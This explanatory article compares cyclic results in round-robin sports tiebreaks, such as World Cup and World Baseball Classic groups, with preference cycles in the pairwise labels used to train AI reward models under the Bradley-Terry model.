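# Circle-of-death cycles in round-robin play and in the human preference comparisons that train AI reward models

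## Round-robins, cycles and how comparisons train a reward model

A round-robin is a competition in which every entrant plays every other. Three teams need three matches, four teams need six, and n teams need n(n − 1)/2. Everyone faces the same opposition, so a strong entrant can recover from one bad day, and the table of wins and losses usually produces a ranking. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each team has one win and one loss, and their head-to-head results cannot break the tie. In sport, this is called a circle of death. The closed chain of results behind it is a cycle, which can include more than three entrants.

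Organisers meet the problem often enough to write rules for it. The Ultimate Players Association's *UPA Manual of Tournament Formats* (1994), a handbook for ultimate frisbee organisers, covers the three-team pool in which every team finishes with one win and one loss. It applies the standard tiebreak rules (rules fixed before play that order entrants who are level) and adds another for when all three teams also have a point differential of zero. A similar four-team tie occurred in football at the 1994 World Cup, where every team in Group E finished with one win, one draw and one loss.

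A round-robin can contain a cycle and still have a clear winner. In a five-player example from an American Mathematical Society column on tournaments, players 2, 3 and 5 form a cycle, but player 3 wins the event outright with three victories. A cycle causes a problem when it leaves the leading entrants tied.

### Condorcet's paradox

Votes can form the same pattern. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet studied elections in which voters compare the candidates two at a time and the majority decides each pair. His paradox needs only three voters, each with a complete and orderly ranking:

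| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, voters 1 and 2 put B above C, and voters 2 and 3 put C above A. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that majority preferences can be intransitive even when each individual's preferences are transitive, meaning that a person who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. No candidate in this example is a Condorcet winner, which is a candidate who wins or ties against every rival in a one-against-one vote.

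A cycle can arise without an even split. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) replaces the three voters with three groups of annotators, the people who judge answers for AI training, and lets the groups differ in size. Everyone prefers A to B except the group that ranks B first, C second and A last, so A's share against B is one minus that group's share of the annotators. The other two pairs work the same way, so there is a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the annotators, as with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%.

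People react differently to a cycle depending on where they find it. The American Mathematical Society's column invites readers to take eight fruits, choose a favourite from each of the 28 pairs, and look for cycles in their choices. Most people who find one conclude that they made a mistake and change an answer. People don't see a cycle among three football teams as a mistake. A majority cycle, in which more than half of the judgments support each link, doesn't fit either case well. It looks like an inconsistent preference, but each voter in Condorcet's example could reread their ballot and find nothing to correct.

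### From a label to a policy

Developers of language models collect very large numbers of pairwise judgments for a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard version in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally use the reward model's scores to train the language model further. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers now also train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a correct solution earns the reward without anyone comparing responses. Comparisons matter most for qualities that are hard to check, such as tone or helpfulness.

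The process by which a single judgment changes the language model starts with a prompt, the request that the model has to answer. The model produces two or more answers, which differ because it samples its words at random according to the probabilities it has computed.

An annotator then reads two of the answers and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a label. An AI judge, a language model that does the annotator's job, can also supply labels, and outsiders do not know how the developers of the latest models divide the work between people and AI judges. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes the interfaces annotators use. Some offer five grades, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight grades, with no tie, but its reward-model training discarded the grades and kept only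 which answer won.

Labels are also relative, so an annotator marks one answer as better even when both are wrong. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns against treating labels as ground truth, since annotators work under instructions, time pressure and their own cultural assumptions, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. It also notes that an annotator may reward a confident but false answer.

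The labels train the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score. Training adjusts the model so that the chosen answer in each labelled pair scores higher than the rejected one.

In the last stage the language model under training, known as the policy, writes fresh answers to many prompts and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the policy may drift from the reference model, which is normally the fine-tuned model it started as. In symbols, training seeks the policy that maximises

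average score − β × KL(policy, reference model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of drifting.

Preference labelling can be seen as a competition in which the answers are the entrants, each label is a match result, and the scores are the final table. However, preference datasets cover far fewer of the possible pairings than sports competitions do. A typical record contains a prompt, one preferred answer and one rejected answer. A cycle can appear only if annotators compare at least three answers to the same prompt, including every pairing around the loop.

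### One score for each answer

The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. If rA and rB are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as 101 and 100. The training algorithm fits the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

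The Bradley-Terry formula came out of round-robin play. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings that chess players use today are closely related to it. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists both sports analytics and AI alignment among the fields that rank things from paired comparisons. A reward model uses the same equation as a rating system for players, with a neural network supplying the ratings.

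That equation leaves no room for a majority cycle, and the proof takes two lines:

- If A beats B more than half the time, then rA > rB. If B beats C more than half the time, then rB > rC.
- It follows that rA > rC, so C must beat A less than half the time.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise shows that reward models in general cannot use a single reward to represent three pairwise probabilities that form a cycle and all exceed one half. The proof requires only that the higher score wins more often than not, so the same limit applies to the older Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. A larger network or more labels would not help, because the model would still produce one number for each answer.

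How much this matters depends on how often people's judgments form cycles. The RLHF Book calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and reports that most preference tuning relies on it. Raheja and Pochhi list transitivity among the assumptions that fail in practice, for instance when one quality decides the comparison of A with B and a different quality decides the comparison of B with C. Both claims can be right, because a model may predict most labels well and still get a particular trio of answers wrong.

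### Lucky results and real cycles

The proof applies to win probabilities, not to individual match results. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for three teams, and A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A beats C about 69% of the time. A is therefore the best team and C the worst. If each pair plays once and the matches are independent, the chance of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31, or about 11%. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69, also about 11%. The total chance of a circle of death is therefore about 22%, even though the teams have a true order.

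The two 11% figures match because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle that arises by chance among any three entrants is equally likely to run in either direction. Hamilton and colleagues list this among the properties that define the model.

A majority cycle is a different thing, because there the underlying probabilities themselves run in a circle. The standard example, which serves from here on as the common test case for several methods, is a cycle of this kind. It has three answers to one prompt and the following shares of judgments:

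| Comparison | Share of judgments for the winner |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% |
| C beats A | 55% |

No answer beats both of its rivals, and no set of three scores can reproduce the table. The wins range from a clear 70% to a narrow 55%. A tiebreak rule can use these differences, but two rules may produce different results.

These numbers can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 30% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 25% rank them B, C, A, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 15% rank them B, A, C. Then 60% prefer A to B (the two 30% groups), 70% prefer B to C (everyone except the group that ranks C first), and 55% prefer C to A (the groups with the orders B, C, A and C, A, B).

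Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair in the standard example, each from an annotator picked at random. The labels form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with a chance of 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.55, or about 23%. They form the reverse cycle about 5% of the time. In the remaining 72% or so of cases, they form a consistent ranking and the cycle doesn't show. The overall chance of seeing a cycle is about 28%, compared with 22% for the three teams that had a true order. Three labels are therefore very weak evidence for or against an underlying cycle.

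Repeating the comparisons distinguishes the two situations. With enough labels for each pair, the observed shares settle near the true ones. The three ordered teams stop producing cycles because A's advantage over C becomes clear. In the standard example, the evidence for the cycle grows stronger, although the 55% link needs the most labels to establish. Sports teams rarely play hundreds of rematches, and organisers do not much mind, since they have to name a champion whether the cycle came from luck or from the way the teams match up.

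They can do so because the tiebreak rule was written before anyone played. Reward-model training also produces an order. Barring exact ties, one of the three answers will receive the highest score, and the policy will learn to favour it. But the training pipeline has no step for writing a rule about answers that beat each other in a circle. What takes the place of the tiebreak rule when a reward model is trained?

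## How sports break a circle of death

Tiebreak rules separate teams with the same wins and losses, and they differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some use only the matches among the tied teams, while others add results against the rest of the field or require another match. If the teams are still level on results, organisers may use disciplinary records or a world ranking, then draw lots or share the title. Most competitions apply several such rules in a fixed order until one separates the teams.

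### Head-to-head results

When two teams are level on points, a head-to-head rule ranks the winner of their match above the loser. When three or more are level, football organisers draw up a table that counts only the matches among those teams. UEFA's *Article 15 Equality of points* (2025), part of the European football body's regulations for futsal qualifiers, uses that table to rank the teams by points, then by goal difference and goals scored.

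The small table works when one of the tied teams has beaten the others. This nearly happened in Pool A of the 2023 World Baseball Classic, a tournament for national teams. According to *The wild 5-team tiebreaker, explained* (2023), a Dutch win in the pool's last game would have left Cuba, Panama and Chinese Taipei tied for second place. Cuba would have finished second because it had beaten both of the others.

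Italy beat the Netherlands instead, and all five teams finished with two wins and two losses. Head-to-head results could not break the tie, because the table of games among the tied teams was the same as the full table. The same happens in every perfect cycle, because head-to-head results only repeat the ones that tied the teams.

Without draws, a whole group can finish tied only if it has an odd number of teams. Five teams play ten games, so each team can win two. Four teams play six games, and six wins cannot be shared equally among four teams.

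Baseball's head-to-head rule is narrower than football's. *2026 World Baseball Classic Standings* states that in a tie of three or more teams, a team moves to the top only if it beat all the others, and to the bottom only if it lost to all of them. Suppose four teams are tied, and in the games among them two teams won twice and two won once. Football's small table would put the first pair above the second, but the baseball rule would leave all four level because no team won or lost all three games.

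### Margins and goals scored

The scores contain more information than the results. Take an invented three-team tournament in which A beats B 4–3, B beats C 2–0 and C beats A 3–2, and suppose the referees also hand out some yellow cards:

| Team | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Goal difference | Yellow cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

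B finishes first on goal difference, A on goals scored, and C on a conduct rule that counts cards. The World Cup uses all three measures, so the winner here would depend on the order in which the organisers listed them.

In a three-team cycle, a team's goal difference is the margin of its win minus the margin of its loss. B leads because it won by two and lost by one. Goal difference leaves all three teams level only when all three wins have the same margin. If the margins differ and one is exactly halfway between the other two, two of the teams stay level.

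According to Modern Ghana's *World Cup 2026*, football's World Cup organisers used goal ratio (goals scored divided by goals conceded) until 1966 and goal difference from 1970. The two measures can rank teams differently. A team that scores three goals and concedes one has a better goal ratio than a team that scores six and concedes three (3 against 2), but a worse goal difference (+2 against +3). Goal ratio is also undefined for a team that concedes nothing.

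Group E of the 1994 World Cup got past goal difference. National Football Teams' *World Cup 1994* lists the six scores:

| Match | Score |
|---|---|
| Italy – Ireland | 0–1 |
| Norway – Mexico | 1–0 |
| Italy – Norway | 1–0 |
| Mexico – Ireland | 2–1 |
| Italy – Mexico | 1–1 |
| Ireland – Norway | 0–0 |

Ireland beat Italy, Italy beat Norway, Norway beat Mexico and Mexico beat Ireland, forming a four-team cycle. The other two matches were draws, so every team had four points. All four wins were by one goal, so every team also had a goal difference of zero. The next tiebreaker was goals scored. Mexico won the group with three, Ireland and Italy had two each, and Norway had one. Ireland took second place because it had beaten Italy. Italy still advanced as one of the best third-placed teams and reached the final. Norway was eliminated with the same record, "unluckily" in UEFA's words.

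Norway could reasonably object to finishing last. When teams have equal goal difference, those that score more also concede more, so ranking them by fewest goals conceded would have reversed the order, with Norway first and Mexico last. Football's use of goals scored is a choice to favour attacking play, and the six results don't require it.

Baseball made the opposite choice. After head-to-head, the World Baseball Classic divides the runs a team allowed by the outs it recorded while fielding, counting only games between the tied teams, and the lowest figure wins. The division corrects for games of different lengths. A full nine-inning game gives the fielding side 27 outs, but a home team that is already ahead does not bat in the last half-inning, which leaves its opponents with 24. *The wild 5-team tiebreaker, explained* gives the figures for Pool A in 2023:

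| Team | Runs allowed | Outs recorded | Runs allowed per out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 15 | 108 | .139 |
| Italy | 17 | 108 | .157 |
| Netherlands | 19 | 102 | .186 |
| Panama | 21 | 105 | .200 |
| Chinese Taipei | 31 | 105 | .295 |

Cuba and Italy advanced. Italy beat the Netherlands 7–1, but if it had won only 4–1, with the same number of outs, the Netherlands would have advanced instead, with .1569 to Italy's .1574.

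The rule ignores runs scored, so Chinese Taipei came last in the tiebreak despite having the best offence in the pool, as Bleacher Report's *World Baseball Classic 2023 scores and reaction from Sunday pool play results* (2023) pointed out. CBS Sports' *World Baseball Classic* called the procedure needlessly complicated and preferred plain run difference. Baseball America's *How Pool A Descended Into a Five-Way Chaotic Tie* guessed that none of 100 diehard fans could explain the quotient. This obscurity is a real drawback, but a smaller one than it sounds, because the teams could read the formula before the first game.

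### Results against the rest of the field

Another approach is to look at how the tied teams did against everyone else. In football this usually means goal difference over all group matches, which was the World Cup's first tiebreak from 1970 until FIFA, the sport's world governing body, changed the order for 2026. Associated Press' *What to know about World Cup tiebreakers* (2026) confirms that head-to-head had never come first at a World Cup before. The regulations now rank teams that are level on points by these criteria, in this order:

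1. Points in the matches between the tied teams.
2. Goal difference in those matches.
3. Goals scored in those matches.
4. Goal difference in all group matches.
5. Goals scored in all group matches.
6. Conduct score. A team loses one point for a yellow card, three for a red card that follows from a second yellow, four for a straight red, and five for a yellow followed by a straight red.
7. The latest FIFA world ranking, and then older editions of it until one separates the teams.

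If the first three criteria separate some of the teams but not others, officials reapply those three criteria to the matches among the teams still tied. ESPN's *World Cup group stage explained* also describes this step.

Putting head-to-head results first matters less in a circle of death than it may appear. In a perfect cycle the tied teams have equal head-to-head points, so the next criterion is goal difference again, counted only in the matches among them. Suppose three invented teams, A, B and C, form a cycle in a group with a weak fourth team, D. A beats D 5–0, while B and C each beat D 1–0. Over all matches A has a goal difference of +5, B has +2 and C has 0, so A would have won the group under the old order. Under the new order the matches against D no longer count, and B wins with +1 to A's 0 and C's −1. The new order would have changed nothing in the 1994 group, because all four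 teams were tied and every match counted either way.

According to Modern Ghana, the reasoning behind the change is that direct results are a fairer test because they exclude freak scores, such as a 7–1 win over a weak opponent. This is a good argument when two teams are level. In a three-team cycle, though, using only direct results means counting two matches per team instead of three, and one lopsided score can still decide the order of the teams.

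The new tiebreaker order did not change any team's position in its group in 2026. Seven of the twelve groups had two teams level on points, and in all seven, overall goal difference would have ranked the pair the same way. No group had three teams level on points.

Chess has no goals to count, so its tiebreaks rely on the strength of the opposition. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and the two best-known formulas are:

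- Sonneborn–Berger score = the final scores of all the opponents a player beat + ½ × the final scores of all the opponents the player drew with.
- Buchholz score = the final scores of all the opponents a player met.

Buchholz scores, which add up the points of a player's opponents, suit the Swiss system, where players meet only part of the field and some have harder opponents than others. They cannot break ties in a round-robin because everyone plays everyone. Each player's Buchholz score is then the total of all points in the event minus the player's own, which is the same for tied players.

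Sonneborn–Berger scores can break a cycle if the field is large enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in a five-player event. E beats A, C and D but loses to B, while D beats only B. E wins the event with three points, D comes last with one, and A, B and C have two each. B's Sonneborn–Berger score is the sum of the points of the players it beat, C and E, which is 2 + 3 = 5. A beat B and D, for 2 + 1 = 3, and C beat A and D, also for 3. B takes second place because it beat the winner, and C can take third because it beat A.

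One objection is that B also lost to D, the weakest player. When two players have equal totals in a round-robin without draws, the one who beat stronger opponents must also have lost to weaker ones, and it isn't obvious that this deserves a reward. The outcome can also depend on games between other players. If D had beaten E, all five players would have finished on two points with a Sonneborn–Berger score of 4 each. The formula also can't separate three leaders who form a cycle and have each beaten everyone else.

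### Playing again

The tied entrants can also play each other again. A play-off adds new results instead of reusing the old ones, so it is the most natural solution when luck caused the tie. However, the schedule often has no room for one. Major League Baseball dropped its tiebreaker games in 2022, when it expanded its postseason.

A three-way play-off can also produce a cycle, so sumo's continues until one wrestler wins two bouts in a row. The winner of the first bout meets the third wrestler. If the third wrestler wins, he meets the loser of the first bout, and the rotation continues until someone wins twice in a row. With three equal wrestlers, the first three bouts have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle and leaving the play-off undecided. The format also slightly favours the two who start, who each win 5/14 of the time, against 4/14 for the one who waits.

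Playing more games cannot reveal a true ranking if none exists. If three teams had the win probabilities of the standard example, a second round-robin would still produce a consistent ranking about 72% of the time, but the order would be due to luck.

### Cards, rankings, lots and shared titles

When scores can't separate the teams, organisers use facts that have little or nothing to do with who beat whom. Of these, the conduct score is the most closely related to play, since it comes from the same matches. FourFourTwo's *What is the FIFA Team Conduct Score* explains that it is the old "fair play" criterion under a new name. GOAL reports that in 2018 Senegal became the first team to go out of a men's World Cup on this rule. Senegal and Japan had drawn with each other and had the same points, goal difference and goals scored, but Japan had fewer yellow cards. The rule fails when the card counts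 match, and it can let a referee's decision about a late tackle determine whether a team advances.

Rankings and seedings (the order of strength that organisers assign before an event) almost always separate tied teams. But they reward past results, so the lower-ranked team knows before the first match that it will lose any tie that the earlier criteria don't break. FIFA accepted this for 2026 by making the world ranking its last criterion.

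Drawing lots uses no information about the teams, but it always produces an order and, unlike a ranking, gives each tied team the same chance. At the 1990 World Cup, officials drew lots to separate Ireland and the Netherlands, who had identical records. The World Baseball Classic still uses lots as its last tiebreaker. According to Fox Sports' *World Baseball Classic Tiebreaker Rules*, the lots come after the run quotient, the same quotient with only earned runs (which exclude runs that result from fielding errors), and batting average.

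Organisers can also let the tie stand. At the Tokyo Olympics, the high jumpers Mutaz Essa Barshim and Gianmarco Tamberi cleared the same height with the same record of misses. They could have had a jump-off, but they asked to share the title, and both received gold medals. Sharing is the only one of these methods that keeps the entrants level, as they are in a perfect cycle. It works for a title or a medal, but not for a single place in the next round.

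### Rules that players know in advance

Competitions publish their tiebreak rules before play begins, which gives the rules much of their authority. The Indy Racing League, an American motor racing series, had no tiebreak rule in its first season, 1996, so it had to name both Scott Sharp and Buzz Calkins champion when they tied on points.

The drawback is that teams plan around rules they know. In its last group match in 2018, Japan was losing 1–0 to Poland, but it had fewer yellow cards than Senegal, which was also losing, so it was set to advance. The yellow-card rule was meant to encourage fair play, but it gave Japan a reason to stop trying to score. The Japanese players spent the final minutes passing the ball among themselves and avoiding tackles, and Japan advanced despite losing the match.

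A tournament's format can give players a reason to lose. Olympic women's doubles badminton first used a round-robin stage in 2012, and a pair's position in its group determined its next opponent. Four pairs that had already qualified tried to lose their last group matches to avoid stronger opponents or compatriots. Officials expelled all four, and the organisers changed the format before the next Games. The link between group position and the knockout draw caused the problem, but a tiebreak rule can create the same incentive whenever it decides who finishes first and who second.

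FIFA's switch from goal difference to head-to-head results as the first tiebreaker in 2026 left some teams with less to play for. A team three points behind with one match left could previously still overtake the team above it on goal difference, but under the new rule it could not if it had already lost to that team. Cyprus Mail's *Head-to-head rule brings early winners and losers* (2026) counted four teams that had won their groups after two matches (Mexico, the United States, Germany and Argentina) and five that were already out. At the 2022 tournament, no team had secured first place after two matches, and Brazil ended up one goal away from losing it to Switzerland.

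How much harm this did depends on what one counts. Six One Five Soccer's *Head-to-head is the wrong tiebreaker for the World Cup* (2026) argued against the rule because 23 of the 48 teams went into the last round with nothing at stake for advancing, although many could still improve their position for the knockout stage. Cyprus Mail found only one match in which neither side had anything to gain, the United States against Turkey in Group D. Most of the other matches still mattered because some third-placed teams would also advance, and goal difference still counted in ranking them.

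Turkey won that match (TNT Sports, *How did teams qualify for World Cup knockout stage?*, 2026), which completed a cycle because the United States had beaten Australia and Australia had beaten Turkey. The cycle had no effect on first place, because the United States finished two points clear. Group E had a cycle too. Germany beat Ivory Coast (FootballTransfers, *The eight teams who have already benefitted from FIFA's crazy new rule*, 2026), Ivory Coast beat Ecuador, and Ecuador beat Germany in the last round. Germany had already secured first place, while Ecuador needed the win to advance as one of the best third-placed teams. Both cycles closed when a team that had already won its group lost its last match, and the tables don't show whether the United States or Germany would have lost if first place had still been open.

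## Where cycles come from and how many chance alone produces

Cycles in preference labels can come from four sources: random errors by annotators, one person weighing several criteria, disagreement among people who are each consistent, and annotators looking more closely at some pairs than at others. More labels will remove the cycles that come from random error, but not the rest.

### Noise in single judgments

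Suppose annotators cannot tell three answers apart and flip a coin for each pair. The three flips have eight equally likely outcomes. In six of them, one answer wins twice and another loses twice, which gives a clear ranking. In the other two, each answer wins once, which forms a cycle. Guessing therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time.

A true order lowers this figure, though not by much when judgments are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if answer A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the three form a cycle about 22% of the time. Raising both rates to 75% halves the chance of a cycle. A's odds against B are then 3 to 1, as are B's against C, so A's odds against C are 9 to 1, a 90% chance of winning. The chance of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, and the chance of the reverse cycle is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90. Each is about 5.6%, so the total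 is about 11%.

The ratio between the chances of the two directions is the product of the odds around the loop. Here the product is one (3 × 3 × 1/9), so the two directions are equally likely. In the standard example the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 1.22, which multiply to about 4.3, and one direction occurs 23% of the time and the other 5%. When the odds multiply to one, their logarithms, called log odds, add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of win probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop.

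A lopsided split does not prove that there is a majority cycle, however. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) discusses a model in which the better entrant wins every match with the same probability p, no matter how much better it is. Three entrants A, B and C, listed from best to worst, then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 24%, with 14.4% in one direction and 9.6% in the other, even though the entrants have a true order. The split is uneven because A beats C no more often than it beats B, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C more often.

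### The repetition test

Repeated comparisons are a better test for a majority cycle. The majority of the labels for each pair decides the link. If A's true share against B is p > ½, the chance that most of k independent labels favour B is at most exp(−2k(p − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as k grows. A true order produces a cycle only if at least one majority is wrong, and a true majority cycle always appears if all the majorities are right.

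| Labels per pair | Chance of a cycle, true order (60%, 60%, 69%) | Chance of a cycle, standard example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 28.5% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| 101 | below 0.1% | 82.6% |
| 1,001 | practically 0% | 99.9% |

The narrowest link needs the most labels. For a 95% chance that the majority falls on the correct side, the 70% link needs about 15 labels, the 60% link about 65 and the 55% link about 270.

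The test fails when the answers are equally good. If every pair is split 50–50, the majority of any odd number of labels is still a coin flip, and cycles keep appearing 25% of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) warn in *Transitivity of Preferences* that choices close to 50% are especially likely to produce false majority cycles in small samples, so the size of each majority needs to be checked as well as its direction. The labels also have to be independent. Asking an AI judge the same question 100 times adds no information if it always returns the same output.

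### Counting cycles among eight answers

A larger set of answers gives cycles more places to appear. With eight answers, as in the American Mathematical Society's fruit exercise, there are 28 pairs and about 268 million possible sets of results. Only 40,320 of these match a ranking, so someone who guessed every time would have about a 0.015% chance of avoiding a cycle.

The number of cycles is therefore more informative than whether there is one. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, proposed counting circular triads, which are cycles of three. Longer cycles need no separate check, because when every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a circular triad. If sᵢ is the number of wins of entrant i among n entrants, then

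circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all the triples. In each triple without a cycle, exactly one entrant beats the other two, and an entrant with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting this number for every entrant leaves the number of cycles.

Eight answers form 56 triples. If a coin flip decides each comparison, a quarter of the triples are cyclic on average, or 14. The maximum number of cyclic triples among n entrants is (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even and (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd. For eight answers the maximum is 20, which occurs when four answers have four wins each and the other four have three each.

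The coefficient of consistency is one minus the number of circular triads divided by the maximum possible number. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the most cyclic result possible. A judge who guesses averages about 0.30 with eight answers, so a positive coefficient does not show that a judge can tell the answers apart. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the coefficient for checking AI judges because it requires no model of how the judge decides. The paper also shows how to estimate it when some pairs are missing, using the share of circular triads among triples with all three comparisons, provided the choice of pairs does not depend on the results.

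The number of circular triads expected from noise depends on how annotators' accuracy varies with the difference in quality between two answers. Eight answers form 56 triads. If annotators pick the better answer 60% of the time in every pair, an average of 56 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 13.4, are circular, barely below the 14 expected from guessing. If the answers are evenly spaced in quality and follow the Bradley–Terry model, with 60% accuracy between neighbours, the average is about 7.8, because annotators rarely misjudge answers that are far apart.

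A single label can also produce a high count. If eight answers are in a perfect order except that the worst beats the best, the win totals are 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the formula gives six circular triads. Reversing two neighbours instead would give none. Regenwetter and colleagues use a list of 102 items, in which reversing one pair creates either one cycle or 100, depending on how far apart the two items are.

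The count is therefore a weak test for results that single scores cannot explain. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) compares a test based on circular triads with one that pools information from all the comparisons, and finds that the triad test has limited power. A count of zero can also be misleading. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that picks a random order on each run and uses it to answer every comparison. It never produces a cycle within a run, but its rankings differ from one run to the next.

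### One person weighing several criteria

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people often compare options one quality at a time and ignore small differences. He tested this with five lotteries, labeled a to e. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with prizes in 2007 dollars, lottery a offered a 7/24 chance of $28.00 and lottery e an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Each step from a to e added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took $1.40 off the prize. Suppose a person chooses by the prize when the chances differ by 2/24 or less, and by the chance of winning when they differ by more. That person picks a over b and b over d for the bigger prize, but d over a for the better chance.

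An annotator could apply the same rule to written answers. If answer A is the best written but has three small errors, B is slightly less well written and has two, and C is the worst written and has one, an annotator who overlooks a difference of one error but not of two will prefer A to B and B to C for the writing, but C to A for having fewer errors.

Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first choices suggested a cycle. Each then chose between every pair of lotteries 20 times over five weekly sessions. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also picks x over z at least half the time. He reported significant violations in five of the eight. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Iverson and Falmagne found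 an error in his statistics in 1985, and that their corrected test left only one significant violation.

Regenwetter and colleagues made the more basic objection that even a real majority cycle in one person's choices does not show that the person ever had a cyclic preference. They describe an academic who meets a student three days a week, at whichever venue is closest to where she is teaching that day. Over time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her ranking by distance has no cycle on any given day, but it changes from day to day.

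Their own test allows for such changes. A consistent ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the three links in a loop, so if every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the three shares around the loop can add up to no more than 2. The standard example passes, with 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.85, but a cycle with 70% on every link would fail. A person who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C only 70% of the time, would also fail. This person picks C over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 2.10, even though the majority choices form a consistent ranking.

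By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants showed a significant violation. In the new experiment, 18 unscreened students made 20 choices for each pair in three sets of lotteries. One student showed significant violations, in two of the sets. Two violations in 54 tests is about what false alarms alone would produce.

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed five experiments with 116 participants, including Tversky's and the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. They compared models of how people weigh the chance of winning against the prize. They found strong support for a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity for 35% of participants, and for a model that breaks the limit of 2 for 23%. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate preferences from noise in two datasets, one of them from those five experiments, and attributed a substantial proportion of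 the violations to genuinely cyclic preferences. However, *Risky decision making* lists several studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

The newer analyses make it likely that a minority of people really have cyclic preferences between such lotteries. But Tversky designed the lotteries to elicit such cycles, so the figures cannot be applied to annotators who compare chatbot answers.

### Disagreement between consistent people

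The academic's three teaching days correspond to Condorcet's three voters, so the limit of 2 also applies to groups. Disagreement alone can produce a majority cycle only if the cycle's links average no more than two-thirds. A stronger cycle needs another explanation, such as individual cycles or uneven attention.

Suppose three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random. Their majority preferences form a cycle only if their rankings are the three in Condorcet's table, or the reverses of those three, in any order. That is 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%. With a very large number of voters, the chance of a cycle rises to about 8.8%. Both are far below the 25% for coin flips, because each voter's three pairwise choices must be consistent with a single ranking.

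Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each of m labellers, where m is at least three, has a strict ranking of all n answers.
- The labellers draw their rankings independently from the same Luce model. In this model every answer has a positive weight. A labeller picks the top answer with a probability proportional to its weight, removes it, and picks the next from the rest in the same way until none is left.
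- All the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, however many answers there are.

The chance of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of labellers and the bounds. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, and the constants no longer depend on the number of labellers.

Each answer has a single weight that all labellers share, so the model has no factions, such as one group that likes short answers and another that likes detail. Whichever of answers i and j a labeller picks first ranks higher, and the chance that it is i equals i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each answer's weight as its score.

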